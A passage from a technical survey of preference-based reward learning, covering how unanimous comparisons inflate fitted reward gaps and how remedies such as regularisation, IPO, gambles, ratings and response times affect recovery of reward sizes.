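where ρ(t) grows so slowly that it eventually becomes negligible beside the first term. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, meaning the shortest weight vector that gives every winner a lead of at least 1. It appears because an answer's pull on the weights shrinks like e^(−lead). Late in training, the answers with the smallest leads therefore supply nearly all of the pull, and gradient descent keeps widening those leads.

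This is fine for a classifier, because only the direction of w affects which class it predicts, but it is a problem for a learner that needs the relative sizes of rewards. Suppose a labeller whose rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 6 compares each pair once. The labeller will rank C above B above A 72% of the time. Given that ranking and a separate reward for each item, the maximum-margin solution is −1, 0 and 1. Gradient descent therefore approaches equal spacing, although C's true lead over B is 5 and B's true lead over A is 1. Repeating the comparison of C with B a hundred times, always with the same answer, wouldn't change the limit.

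When the reward depends on features, the spacing depends on the features and their units, the training algorithm, and the shape of the loss. Soudry and colleagues multiplied one feature by 20 and trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. After two million passes through the data, Adam had not converged to the maximum-margin direction that ordinary gradient descent approaches. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Savarese and colleagues, 2018) shows that this convergence result holds for losses whose tails shrink fast enough, including the logistic loss, and fails for heavier tails.

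Even when the theorem applies, training may take a long time to approach the limit. The training loss falls as 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes late training as mostly increasing the size of the weights while slowly rotating their direction. A reward model trained for a normal length of time may therefore have neither the labeller's spacing nor the maximum-margin spacing.

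Held-out answers can reveal the inflated scale. If the maximum-margin solution gets at least one of them wrong, the held-out log-loss eventually rises like log t. Soudry and colleagues show this pattern in a neural network that classifies small photographs, whose validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between passes 50 and 4,000 through the data while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise using the error rate, not the loss, to decide when to stop. That is sensible for a classifier, or for a reward model that only has to rank replies. A learner that needs the sizes of the reward gaps should use the loss instead, because a rising held-out log-loss means that the fitted probabilities have become too extreme. If the held-out answers are also unanimous, their loss falls along with the training loss and doesn't reveal the problem.

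### The remedy sets the size

The usual remedies all produce a finite gap. They produce different ones, as the table shows for a single pair with a unanimous record.

| Remedy | Setting | Fitted gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty of ½λg² | λ = 0.01 | 3.4 |
| Penalty of ½λg² | λ = 0.001 | 5.2 |
| Label smoothing | winner's label is 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Label smoothing | winner's label is 0.99 | 4.6 |
| Early stopping | 100 steps | 4.6 |
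| Early stopping | 10,000 steps | 9.2 |
| Bounded rewards | between 0 and 6 | 6 |

With the penalty, the learner minimises log(1 + e^(−g)) + ½λg². The slope is zero when

1 / (1 + e^g) = λg,

which has one solution for each positive λ. A penalty of this kind is equivalent to a prior belief about the gap. For twenty answers, λ = 0.01 corresponds to believing beforehand that the gap follows a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 2.2, and λ = 0.001 to a standard deviation of 7.1. The learner could ask whether either belief is reasonable, but people usually pick λ by how well the model ranks new pairs, which says little about the scale.

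The gap also depends on whether the software averages the log-loss over the answers or sums it. With twenty answers and λ = 0.01, summing gives a gap of 5.8 instead of 3.4. Summing at least makes the gap larger when the unanimous record is longer, as it should.

Label smoothing replaces the label 1 with a number s slightly below 1, as if a share 1 − s of the answers had gone the other way. The loss is then lowest at a gap of log(s/(1 − s)), however many answers there are. Adding a lapse rate to the response model doesn't make the optimum finite, because a larger gap still fits a unanimous record better.

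The penalty and smoothing also distort gaps that the data could have determined. With unlimited answers from a logistic labeller, the true gaps of 1 and 5 become 0.95 and 3.2 under the penalty with λ = 0.01, and 0.89 and 2.8 under smoothing to 0.95. In both cases, the ratio of the larger gap to the smaller falls from 5 to a little over 3.

Early stopping depends on both the number of steps and their size, and making the steps ten times larger eventually adds about 2.3 to the reward gap. Limiting the rewards to a fixed range avoids this dependence on training time, but if one option always beats another, the winner's reward goes to the top of the range and the loser's to the bottom. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 6, and the labeller always ranks C above B above A. If every pair is equally common, a range from 0 to 6 gives rewards of 0, 3 and 6. B's reward is three times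 too large even though the range is exactly right. A learner with these rewards would be indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C, although the gamble is better by 2 under the true rewards.

### Why a penalty on the policy does not help

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, or reference policy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this penalty can't limit the damage from an inflated reward if the answers are deterministic and the learner fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

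Let τ be the strength of the penalty and π_ref the reference policy. By the formula given earlier for the best policy π, the probabilities of two replies y and y′ have the ratio

π(y) / π(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] · e^((r(y) − r(y′))/τ).

If y always beats y′, the Bradley-Terry reward gap between them is infinite. It stays infinite when divided by τ, so the policy never produces y′, however large τ is. The problem is worse with finite data, because answers can be unanimous by chance. A reply that people prefer 80% of the time has a 51% chance of winning its first three comparisons, and a pair compared only once is always unanimous.

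Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is especially exposed, because it has no separate reward model. It puts

τh, where h = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)),

in the place of the reward gap in the logistic log-loss. On a unanimous pair the loss falls as h grows, without limit. Older methods that train a separate reward model do better in practice, according to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, because the reward model underfits. With a finite gap, the penalty works again. Suppose τ = 5 and the two replies start out equally likely. A fitted gap of 3.4 gives the better reply a probability of 66%, and a gap of 5.2 gives it 74%. The policy still depends on how someone regularised the reward model.

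A toy problem with three possible replies illustrates the failure. Each pair of replies has one answer, and the answers all fit a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put essentially all its probability on the top-ranked reply at every value of τ tested.

### Identity preference optimisation

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the log-odds as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. They define a family of objectives in which the learner maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus τ times the divergence from the reference policy. Here p is the probability that the policy's reply beats one drawn from a fixed distribution μ. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, maximising this objective is ordinary reward learning. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets Ψ(p)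 = p, so the first term is the win rate itself.

The best policy then has the same form as before, with a reply's average win rate against μ in place of its reward. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no record of answers can make them infinite. For two equally likely replies, one of which always wins, the average win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, because each reply sometimes meets a copy of itself and wins half the time. The winner gets probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. On individual answers, the training loss is

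(h − 1/(2τ))².

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that the square keeps h from moving far from its target, while the DPO loss does not. In the toy problem, IPO stayed near the reference policy when τ was large. Those experiments had only three or four possible replies, and the paper leaves tests on language models to future work.

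IPO assumes that a reply's value is its win rate against μ, rather than assuming the Bradley-Terry model. This assumption is much worse than the logistic one for recovering reward gaps. For a single pair of replies in which one wins with probability p, the implied gap τh is p − ½. A true logistic gap of 5 becomes 0.493 and a gap of 8 becomes 0.4997, so IPO avoids infinite gaps by mapping all large gaps to nearly the same value.

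The values also depend on the opponents. Suppose μ produces A, B and C equally often and the labeller is logistic, with rewards of 0, 1 and 6 respectively. C's lead over B in average win rate is then 2.7 times B's lead over A. If μ instead produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C's lead over B is only 1.5 times B's lead over A. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the explicit formula for IPO's best policy to separate the effect of the sampling distribution from that of the reference policy. Calandriello and colleagues study the case where the model being trained generates the opponents, so a reply's value changes as the model does. Training then settles at a Nash equilibrium, a policy that is the best response to itself. In the corresponding game, two players compete to produce the preferred reply, and each is penalised for moving away from the reference policy.

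Two papers responding to IPO concern the policy it produces. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss controls only the ratio between two replies' probabilities. For example, three replies might start out equally likely, with τ = 1 and a dataset that compares only the first two. The loss is then zero if those two have probabilities of 33% and 20%, and also if they have 3.3% and 2%, with the third reply taking the rest. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example themselves. Their proof of a unique solution requires μ to cover every reply the reference policy can produce, and *Preference as Reward* argues that real data almost never provide enough constraints.

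The other objection is that the target 1/(2τ) is the same for every pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the losing reply is sufficiently more likely than the winner under the reference policy, it remains more likely under a policy with zero IPO loss. At τ = 1, a losing reply that starts out twice as likely as the winner is still 1.2 times as likely after training to zero loss. The implied reward is higher for the winner, since it measures the change from the reference policy, but ranking the replies by their final probabilities would give the wrong order.

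### Bayesian reward models and other recent remedies

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior belief about the gap, updates it with the answers and reports a range. If the prior treats every value of C's chance of beating B as equally likely, then after twenty wins for C the gap lies between 1.9 and 6.0 with 90% probability. Jeffreys' prior, another conventional choice, puts more weight on chances near 0 and 1 and gives a range of 2.3 to 9.2. Switching priors moves the lower end by 0.4 and the upper end by 3.2, because the answers constrain only the lower end. The Bayesian range shows this uncertainty, which a single fitted gap hides.

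In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) build a prior into a neural reward model. Their model takes N example comparisons along with the pair to be judged, so a user can steer it towards different preferences without retraining. It outputs a utility and a confidence score for each reply. The utilities and confidence scores of two replies define a Beta distribution over the probability that one beats the other, with a mean equal to the usual sigmoid of the difference in utility. The training loss rewards confidence in the observed winner and adds λ/N times the divergence from a prior.

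They prove that this loss has a unique, finite minimum for each pair. With a uniform prior, the winner's mean probability at the minimum is (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ), which corresponds to a gap of

log(1 + N/λ).

With λ = 1, this is 0.69 for one example and 2.8 for sixteen. With λ = 0.1 and sixteen examples, it is 5.1. The optimum is finite, but λ and N again determine its size. The N examples also come from other prompts, so they aren't repeated answers about the same pair. The theorem also assumes the model can set each pair's mean and confidence freely, whereas a real network shares its weights across all pairs.

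The experiments used two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as the number of examples grew, but RM-Bench tests only whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher. A test on moral dilemmas comes closer to measuring probabilities. Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the example comparisons and checked whether the model's preferences shifted in proportion. The model's calibration error was lower than that of a language model acting as judge. Matching the mix of answers in the examples is still different from recovering how much better one reply is than another.

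Other remedies change how the policy is trained. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) first train a reward model, then train the policy to match both that model's reward differences and the raw answers. They report higher expected rewards than DPO on two standard datasets. This gives the policy finite targets, but their sizes depend on how the reward model was trained, and that model learned from the same kind of binary answers.

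Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the usual divergence penalty is too weak in any case, and add a second one, the χ² divergence. Suppose training raises a reply's probability from 0.1% to 90%. The usual divergence is then only about 5.9, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The χ² divergence depends on the average of the ratio, which is about 810. They prove that their method limits how much an inaccurate reward can harm the policy when the data cover few of the possible replies. But the proof assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and a fixed maximum, which excludes fully deterministic answers. The guarantee also applies only to the policy's performance, not to the recovered reward gaps.

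*ResponseRank* supplements the yes-or-no answers with a sign of how strong each preference is, such as how quickly the labeller answered. It ranks comparisons by this sign and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps. Since people differ in speed, it ranks comparisons only within groups, for example those from a single labeller. In simulations with known rewards, it matched a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full dataset while using 61% to 83% of the data. If answers were fast for C versus B and slow for B versus A, the method would infer that the first gap is larger, which it couldn't do from unanimous choices alone. The overall scale remains undetermined, because if every ranking is consistent, scaling up all the rewards still lowers the loss.

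## Choosing questions that reveal the size of reward differences

The remedies for unanimous answers all make the estimated reward gap finite, but the learner's settings determine its size. A learner who can still question the labeller can do better by asking questions whose answers depend on the size of the true gap.

### What it costs to measure a gap

Suppose a labeller follows the logistic model with β = 1 and compares the same two items n times. The observed share of wins has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. To get the gap, the learner takes the log-odds, whose slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), and this multiplies the variance by the square of the slope:

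Var(estimated gap) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n] × [1/(p(1 − p))]² = 1 / (n p(1 − p)).

For a gap g, 1/(p(1 − p)) equals e^g + 2 + e^(−g), so a standard error of s requires

n ≈ (e^g + 2 + e^(−g)) / s².

A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 500 answers at a gap of 1, 15,000 at a gap of 5 and 2.2 million at a gap of 10. For large gaps, the worse item has to win about 100 times to reach this precision. It wins once in 149 comparisons at a gap of 5 and once in about 22,000 at a gap of 10.

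### Splitting a large gap into smaller ones

The learner needs far fewer answers if other items lie between the two. Suppose nine items divide a gap of 10 into ten gaps of 1. The learner can measure each small gap and add the results. The variances also add, so a total variance of 0.01 requires a variance of 0.001 for each small gap, which takes about 5,100 answers. All ten gaps take about 51,000 answers, 43 times fewer than the direct comparison.

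With k equal links, the total number of answers is

N ≈ k² (e^(g/k) + 2 + e^(−g/k)) / s².

The table applies this to a gap of 10 and a standard error of 0.1. The last column shows the estimate the learner would reach with unlimited answers if 1% of answers were random and the learner did not account for the randomness.

| Links | Gap per link | Total answers | Estimated gap with 1% random answers |
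| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 2,200,000 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 60,000 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 23,000 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 51,000 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4,000,000 | 9.9 |

A chain needs the fewest comparisons when each link has a reward gap of about 2.4, at which the better item wins 92% of the time. Shorter links are easier to measure individually, but there are more of them and their errors accumulate. At the best length, measuring a total gap g with standard error s takes about 2.3g²/s² comparisons, so the number grows with the square of the total gap instead of exponentially.

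The effect of lapses, shown in the last column, may matter even more in practice. A 1% lapse rate nearly halves the direct estimate but hardly affects the linked ones, because a few random clicks barely change a probability of 0.73 or 0.92.

Linking requires the gaps to add up, which they do only if a single set of rewards can produce the answers. It also requires suitable items. For the gap of 5 between B and C, a reply D with a reward of 3.5 would reduce the number of answers needed from 15,000 to 5,700. If no such reply is available, the learner has to find or generate one.

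The same exponential appears in theoretical guarantees for language-model training. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for DPO in which the number of comparisons needed for a given policy quality grows as R²e^(4R), where R is the largest possible reward. Other proofs have a smaller exponent. These are upper bounds, so some datasets may need fewer comparisons.

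The exponential may be avoidable if the learner can generate new replies during training. According to Viano and colleagues, *Avoiding exp(r) scaling in RLHF through preference-based exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses this approach to move the exponential into lower-order terms, which matter less as answers accumulate. Other researchers conjecture that the exponential is unavoidable for a fixed dataset. The table suggests that one reason new replies could help is that some may fall between a bad reply and a good one.

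### How many questions a learner needs

At the start, a learner has no idea where the items lie, so it can't pick good links. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies how many questions such a learner needs. The tasks last H steps, with m possible state-action pairs at each step, and the reward can differ from step to step. The learner may ask about any two trajectories, but it usually picks two that differ at only one step, so the labeller in effect compares two state-action pairs.

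The learner tries to identify the set of compatible rewards. Under the logistic model, rewards in this set differ only by a constant at each step. Under the step model, the set also includes every positive rescaling of these rewards and, in a one-step task, every reward function that gives the same ranking.

Drago and colleagues measure error by the Hausdorff distance between the true compatible set and the set that fits the answers so far. This is the greatest distance from any reward function in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other. The distance between two reward functions is their largest difference at any state-action pair.

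They start with a labeller who follows the step model. If the learner has to choose all its questions in advance, it may need

H m(m − 1)/2

of them, which is every pair at every step. Two items may be neighbours in the true order, and then only a direct comparison shows which is better. A learner that sees each answer before asking the next question can sort the items instead, and the lower bound falls to the order of H m log₂ m. With 100 items and one step, the learner needs 4,950 questions if it chooses them in advance. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, needs at most 573, and no method can guarantee fewer than 525.

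Leaving out a single necessary question can be as bad as asking none. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 6, and the learner knows that B and C both beat A but hasn't compared B with C. Rewards of 0, 0.01 and 6 for A, B and C fit these answers, and so do rewards of 0, 6 and 0.01. The inapproximability theorem shows that, under the step model, removing any question from a set that is just sufficient can leave an error as large as the whole range of rewards. The worst-case error is therefore either zero or the maximum.

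"No error" here means that the learner has found the right compatible set, which may still contain very different rewards. For example, after all three comparisons of A, B and C, the set includes both (0, 0.01, 6) and (0, 5.99, 6).

### Why near-even questions help

Under the logistic model, the learner can recover the sizes of reward differences. If the labeller could report exact probabilities, m − 1 questions per step would be enough to connect all the items, and the inverse formula would convert each probability to a reward difference. Since real labellers give only yes-or-no answers, the learner has to repeat each question and estimate the probability from the answers.

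Drago and colleagues rate a set of questions by its index V, the smallest value of p(1 − p) among them. The index can't exceed 1/4, which it reaches only if every question is an even split. To achieve an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, their method needs at most on the order of

m⁴ H ln(1/δ) / (ε² V²)

answers, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming that the range of rewards isn't too large relative to m.

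The best way to connect A, B and C is to compare B with A and C with B. The index is then 0.0066, which comes from comparing C with B. Comparing C with A instead of B would lower the index to 0.0025. More generally, the best set of questions compares each item with its neighbour in the order.

The bound overstates how many answers near-certain questions require. It grows as 1/V², whereas the variance formula grows as 1/V. For C against B, these factors are about 22,600 and 150. The bound grows faster because its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for the smaller variation in an observed share when the true probability is close to 1.

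Questions about similar items work best in both the Bradley-Terry model and the normal-curve model, because a change in the reward gap alters the answer probability most when the two answers are equally likely. Drago and colleagues find this counterintuitive and suggest that it may be a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model, but the normal-curve model's tails flatten even faster.

The index also does not account for how errors accumulate along a chain. If 101 items lie 0.1 apart, comparing each with its neighbour gives an index close to 1/4, but measuring the gap between the first and last items this way still takes many comparisons, as the table of links shows. To measure that gap, the learner should skip most of the items and compare ones about 2.4 apart.

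### Searching for the best comparisons

The learner doesn't know the probabilities in advance, so Drago and colleagues' algorithm learns which questions are useful as it asks them. In each round it asks every remaining question once and updates a range of plausible values for that question's p(1 − p). It then discards a question if the optimistic estimate of the index for every set containing it is lower than the pessimistic estimate for the best set. The search stops when only one set remains, or when the optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the best index are within a factor of 1 + λ. A second stage repeats the chosen questions and converts their answers to rewards. With a suitable λ, the bound on the total has the same order as the bound for a learner given the best questions from the start.

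The tests used random five-step tasks with 9, 25 or 49 state-action pairs and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum of 1, 3 or 5. With 9 pairs and a maximum of 5, the average best index ranged from 0.14 to 0.19 across the five steps. With 49 pairs, it was about 0.23 to 0.24 because the items were closer together.

Finding the very best questions was rarely worth the effort. With 9 pairs and a maximum reward of 5, the search took about 191,000 rounds at λ = 0.1 and 4,600 at λ = 1, but reached almost the same index in both cases. These are averages over only five random tasks, and the results varied widely between tasks.

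The learned rewards led to near-optimal policies at every accuracy setting tested, including very loose ones. The method used so many answers that its errors were much smaller than the settings allowed. The simulations confirm that the method works but don't show how few answers would have been enough. The analysis also assumes the learner can construct any trajectory without effort, whereas a robot would first have to produce the behaviour.

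### Order and size need different questions

Pukdee and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons between items with large gaps, which they call margins. This seems to be the opposite advice, but it doesn't conflict with the recommendation above, because they define accuracy as the share of pairs that the learned reward puts in the right order. By that definition, an estimate of 3 for a gap of 5 is correct, and an estimate of −0.1 for a gap of 0.1 is wrong.

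The next table compares the two goals for a single pair. The second column gives the number of answers needed for the majority to be right with 95% probability.

| True gap | Answers to find the order | Answers to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | about 1,080 | 401 |
| 1 | 11 | 509 |
| 5 | 1 | 15,042 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 million |

The first row understates how many answers are needed to measure small gaps, because a standard error of 0.1 is as large as the gap itself. For a fixed error relative to the gap, a gap of about 2.4 again needs the fewest answers.

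Pukdee and colleagues start from the observation that an estimated gap has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true gap. Large margins therefore tolerate large errors. The size of the errors depends on a second quantity, connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs constrain the rewards that the learner will need later:

λ_conn = min over f and g of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g).

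Here f and g are any two reward functions the model can express. The numerator is how much their gaps differ, on average, over the training pairs. The denominator is how much the functions differ on the test replies, ignoring constants. Low connectivity means that two functions can have similar gaps on the training pairs but differ greatly on the test replies. Suppose the replies to a prompt fall into two groups, and no training pair includes a reply from each. If the model can shift one group's rewards by a constant, connectivity is zero.

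If each item has its own free reward, connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian matrix, a standard measure of how tightly a network holds together. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for any k > 0,

accuracy ≥ P(|true gap| ≥ k) − D K / (k² λ_conn),

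where D is a constant and K measures the flexibility of the model and shrinks as answers accumulate. A larger k reduces the second term, but fewer pairs then have a gap of at least k.

In synthetic experiments, replacing the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order made the order much easier to learn from small samples, especially for pairs whose rewards had been very close. This replacement would be useless to a learner who wants the original spacing. In another experiment, multiplying all the rewards by a larger constant increased the margins but lowered connectivity. Choosing the losing replies to raise connectivity improved accuracy when the constant was large, but not when it was small, because the margins were then the bottleneck.

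They also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, using fixed features from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They tested all four on comparisons from UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, after a separate reward model had relabelled them.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Order accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
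| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP led to better accuracy than the two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, despite its smaller margins. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity. UltraFeedback, which had both a large margin and fairly high connectivity, led to the best accuracy.

It is hard to separate two causes with only four datasets, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it matched the test data. PKU-SafeRLHF also did about as well as HH-RLHF despite having roughly a quarter of its connectivity. The margins come from the fitted rewards, whose scale depends on how training handles near-certain answers, so they don't directly measure how strongly people preferred the winning replies.

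### Asking a deterministic labeller about gambles

Under the logistic model, questions whose two answers are about equally likely can reveal the size of a reward difference because the labeller sometimes chooses the worse item. If the labeller always chooses the better item, repeating a question adds no information, and the learner has to ask about choices between gambles instead.

Suppose a gamble gives C with probability q and A otherwise. As in the earlier example, a labeller with rewards of 0, 1 and 6 is indifferent between this gamble and B at q = 1/6. More generally, the indifference point is

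q* = (r(B) − r(A)) / (r(C) − r(A)).

The learner can find q* by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. At q = 0.5 the gamble is worth 3 and the labeller takes it, so q* is below 0.5. At 0.25 the gamble is worth 1.5 and the labeller takes it again. At 0.125 it is worth 0.75 and the labeller chooses B, so q* lies between 0.125 and 0.25. After ten answers the range is 1/1,024 wide, or about 0.001. C's lead over B must then be between 4.99 and 5.02 times B's lead over A. The learner would need 1,023 questions to get the same precision if they were fixed in advance.

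Each additional item with a reward between those of A and C takes another ten answers. This procedure recovers the rewards up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

Each answer halves the range in which q* can lie, so the number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. If C had a reward of 1,001, for example, q* would be about 0.001, and ten answers would show only that C's lead over B is between 511 and 1,023 times B's lead over A.

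A nearly deterministic labeller occasionally gives a wrong answer, which sends this search into the wrong half of the range and keeps it there for every later question. The learner can reduce this risk by repeating questions, especially early ones, or by fitting a response model to all the answers.

Gambles also help with a noisy labeller, because they can replace missing items in a chain. A coin flip between B and C has an expected reward of 3.5, the same as the reward of reply D, which reduced the number of answers needed to measure the gap between B and C to 5,700. The gap between B and the coin flip is 2.5. Measuring it with a standard error of 0.05 and doubling the result gives the gap between B and C, and also takes about 5,700 answers. This requires the labeller to make errors on gambles at the same rate as on guaranteed outcomes with equally large gaps.

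All of these calculations assume that the labeller maximises expected reward. Suppose a labeller treats an 8% chance as if it were one in six, the kind of distortion prospect theory describes. The labeller is then indifferent at q = 0.08, and the learner infers that C's lead over B is 11.5 times B's lead over A, although the true ratio is 5. More answers would only make the learner more confident in the wrong ratio. The learner could look for such distortions by measuring the same item's position with several gambles and checking whether the results agree.

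### Learning from decisions people already make

A learner may not need to invent gambles, because many ordinary decisions already have uncertain outcomes. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use inverse decision theory to analyse what an observer can infer from these decisions about how bad a person considers different mistakes.

Their main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. There are four possible outcomes, but only one number, c, affects the decision. If we subtract a constant and rescale the rewards, an unnecessary treatment has a loss of c and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. The doctor minimises the expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor with c = 0.1 considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary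 treatment.

If the observer knows each patient's probability, estimating c means finding the point where the decisions switch. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate is within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c is roughly how densely the patients' probabilities cluster around c. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1. An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence then takes about 370 decisions. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes about 3,700. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

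Choosing the questions is much more efficient than observing decisions. Locating a threshold to within about 0.001 takes ten answers about chosen gambles, but roughly 3,700 observed decisions even if they are spread evenly. Most observed decisions are far from the threshold and add nothing to what the observer already knows. But Laidlaw and Russell point out that people may answer hypothetical questions differently from how they act, which is one reason to study real decisions.

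If every case is clear-cut, the observer can't find c. Any doctor treats a patient who is definitely having a heart attack and sends a healthy patient home, whatever c is. Laidlaw and Russell prove that every estimation method then fails for some value of c, however many decisions it uses.

Laidlaw and Russell also consider doctors who decide imperfectly. If the observer knows that a doctor uses only blood pressure and heart rate, the observer can recalculate each patient's probability from those two measurements. The same formula then applies under a technical condition. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor uses, the required number of decisions can grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the guarantee needs a further condition. Throughout, they assume that people minimise expected cost and that the observer knows the true probabilities. They acknowledge that both assumptions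 may fail in practice.

### Ratings

A labeller can also report the size of a preference directly, by scoring both items. Viano and colleagues combine such ratings with comparisons. One of their methods assumes that the difference between two ratings equals the true reward gap plus normally distributed noise with variance v. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of one comparison and its rating difference d is then

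log σ(g) − (d − g)² / (2v),

where g is the winner's reward minus the loser's.

The second term doesn't flatten as the gap grows. A rating difference supplies 1/v units of information about the gap and a comparison supplies p(1 − p), where the variance of an estimate is one divided by the total information. If the noise in a rating difference has a standard deviation of 3, one rating difference is worth about half a comparison at a gap of 1, 17 comparisons at a gap of 5 and 2,400 at a gap of 10. Even inaccurate ratings can therefore be very useful when the answers are nearly deterministic. Viano and colleagues prove a corresponding result for training policies, in which the exponential dependence on the largest reward becomes polynomial.

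The ratings have to be in the same units as the reward and correct on average. If a scale ends at 10, an excellent reply and an extraordinary one may both get a 10, and more ratings won't reveal the difference between them.

A second method by Viano and colleagues doesn't assume normally distributed noise. Its error bound is as good as the better of the bounds for comparisons alone and ratings alone. This holds only if the user chooses how heavily to rely on the ratings based on the sizes of the two errors, which are usually unknown. In an experiment with the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers swapped the winner's and loser's ratings in up to 30% of the data. Performance dropped quickly when the method relied heavily on the ratings and hardly changed when it relied on them less. The experiment measured how often another model chose the trained chatbot's replies, so it doesn't show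 whether the learned reward differences were accurate.

### Response times, stated strength and agreement

Weaker signals can show which of two gaps is larger without giving the size of either. *ResponseRank* can use any of several such outside signals to rank comparisons by strength. If there are only three items, A, B and C, a ranking of gaps can't show that C's lead over B is five times B's lead over A. Rankings over many items at different positions can narrow down the ratios and, in the ideal case, identify the reward up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

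The paper compares three signals on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot replies. The test was RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark that tests whether reward models identify the better replies.

- *Agreement.* Ranking comparisons by how many of the four people agreed raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. It also matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.
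- *Stated strength.* Using each person's own label of "slight" or "clear" raised the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41).
- *Response time.* Ranking by speed did poorly, even when the method compared times only within one person's answers and among texts of similar length.

Agreement had the clearest benefit, but measuring it requires several people to answer the same question, so needing fewer pairs doesn't necessarily mean needing fewer answers. Agreement also only estimates the answer probability, so if all four people prefer C to B and B to A, it can't show which reward gap is larger.

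Response times can still vary when the choices don't, so they could be useful when answers are nearly deterministic. In the experiment with tilted bars that Xing analysed, response times carried far more information about the size of the difference than a single choice did. The failure on MultiPref may be due to how the data were collected. The recorded times included rating several qualities and writing justifications, so a fair test would time only the choice.

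Better benchmark scores also don't prove that a model has learned the sizes of the gaps. On MultiPref's own test data, even random strength rankings beat the standard Bradley-Terry model, apparently because the ranking loss reduces overfitting. The researchers therefore also measured the correlation between the true and learned absolute gaps in simulations with known rewards. Evenly spaced rewards of 0, 3 and 6 rank A, B and C correctly, but the correlation between their gaps and the true gaps is only 0.65.

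## Recovering rewards from success and failure labels

Comparisons, gambles and ratings all need a labeller who can judge how good an outcome is. Many learners get only a success or failure label for each attempt, for example from a program that checks answers to mathematics problems or a user who clicks a thumbs-up button. If the learner can repeat the same kind of attempt, it can estimate the probability of success. The labels cannot identify anything beyond this probability, and the learner has to choose how to turn it into a reward.

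### Three rewards from one probability

The usual candidates for the reward are the success probability p, its logarithm log p, and the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)). The logistic decoder gives the log-odds if it treats a label as a comparison with a fixed threshold.

| Outcome | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Succeeds with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.2 |
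| Succeeds with probability 0.9999 | 0.9999 | −0.0001 | 9.2 |
| Even chance of the 0.5 or the 0.9999 outcome | 0.75 | −0.35 | 4.6 |

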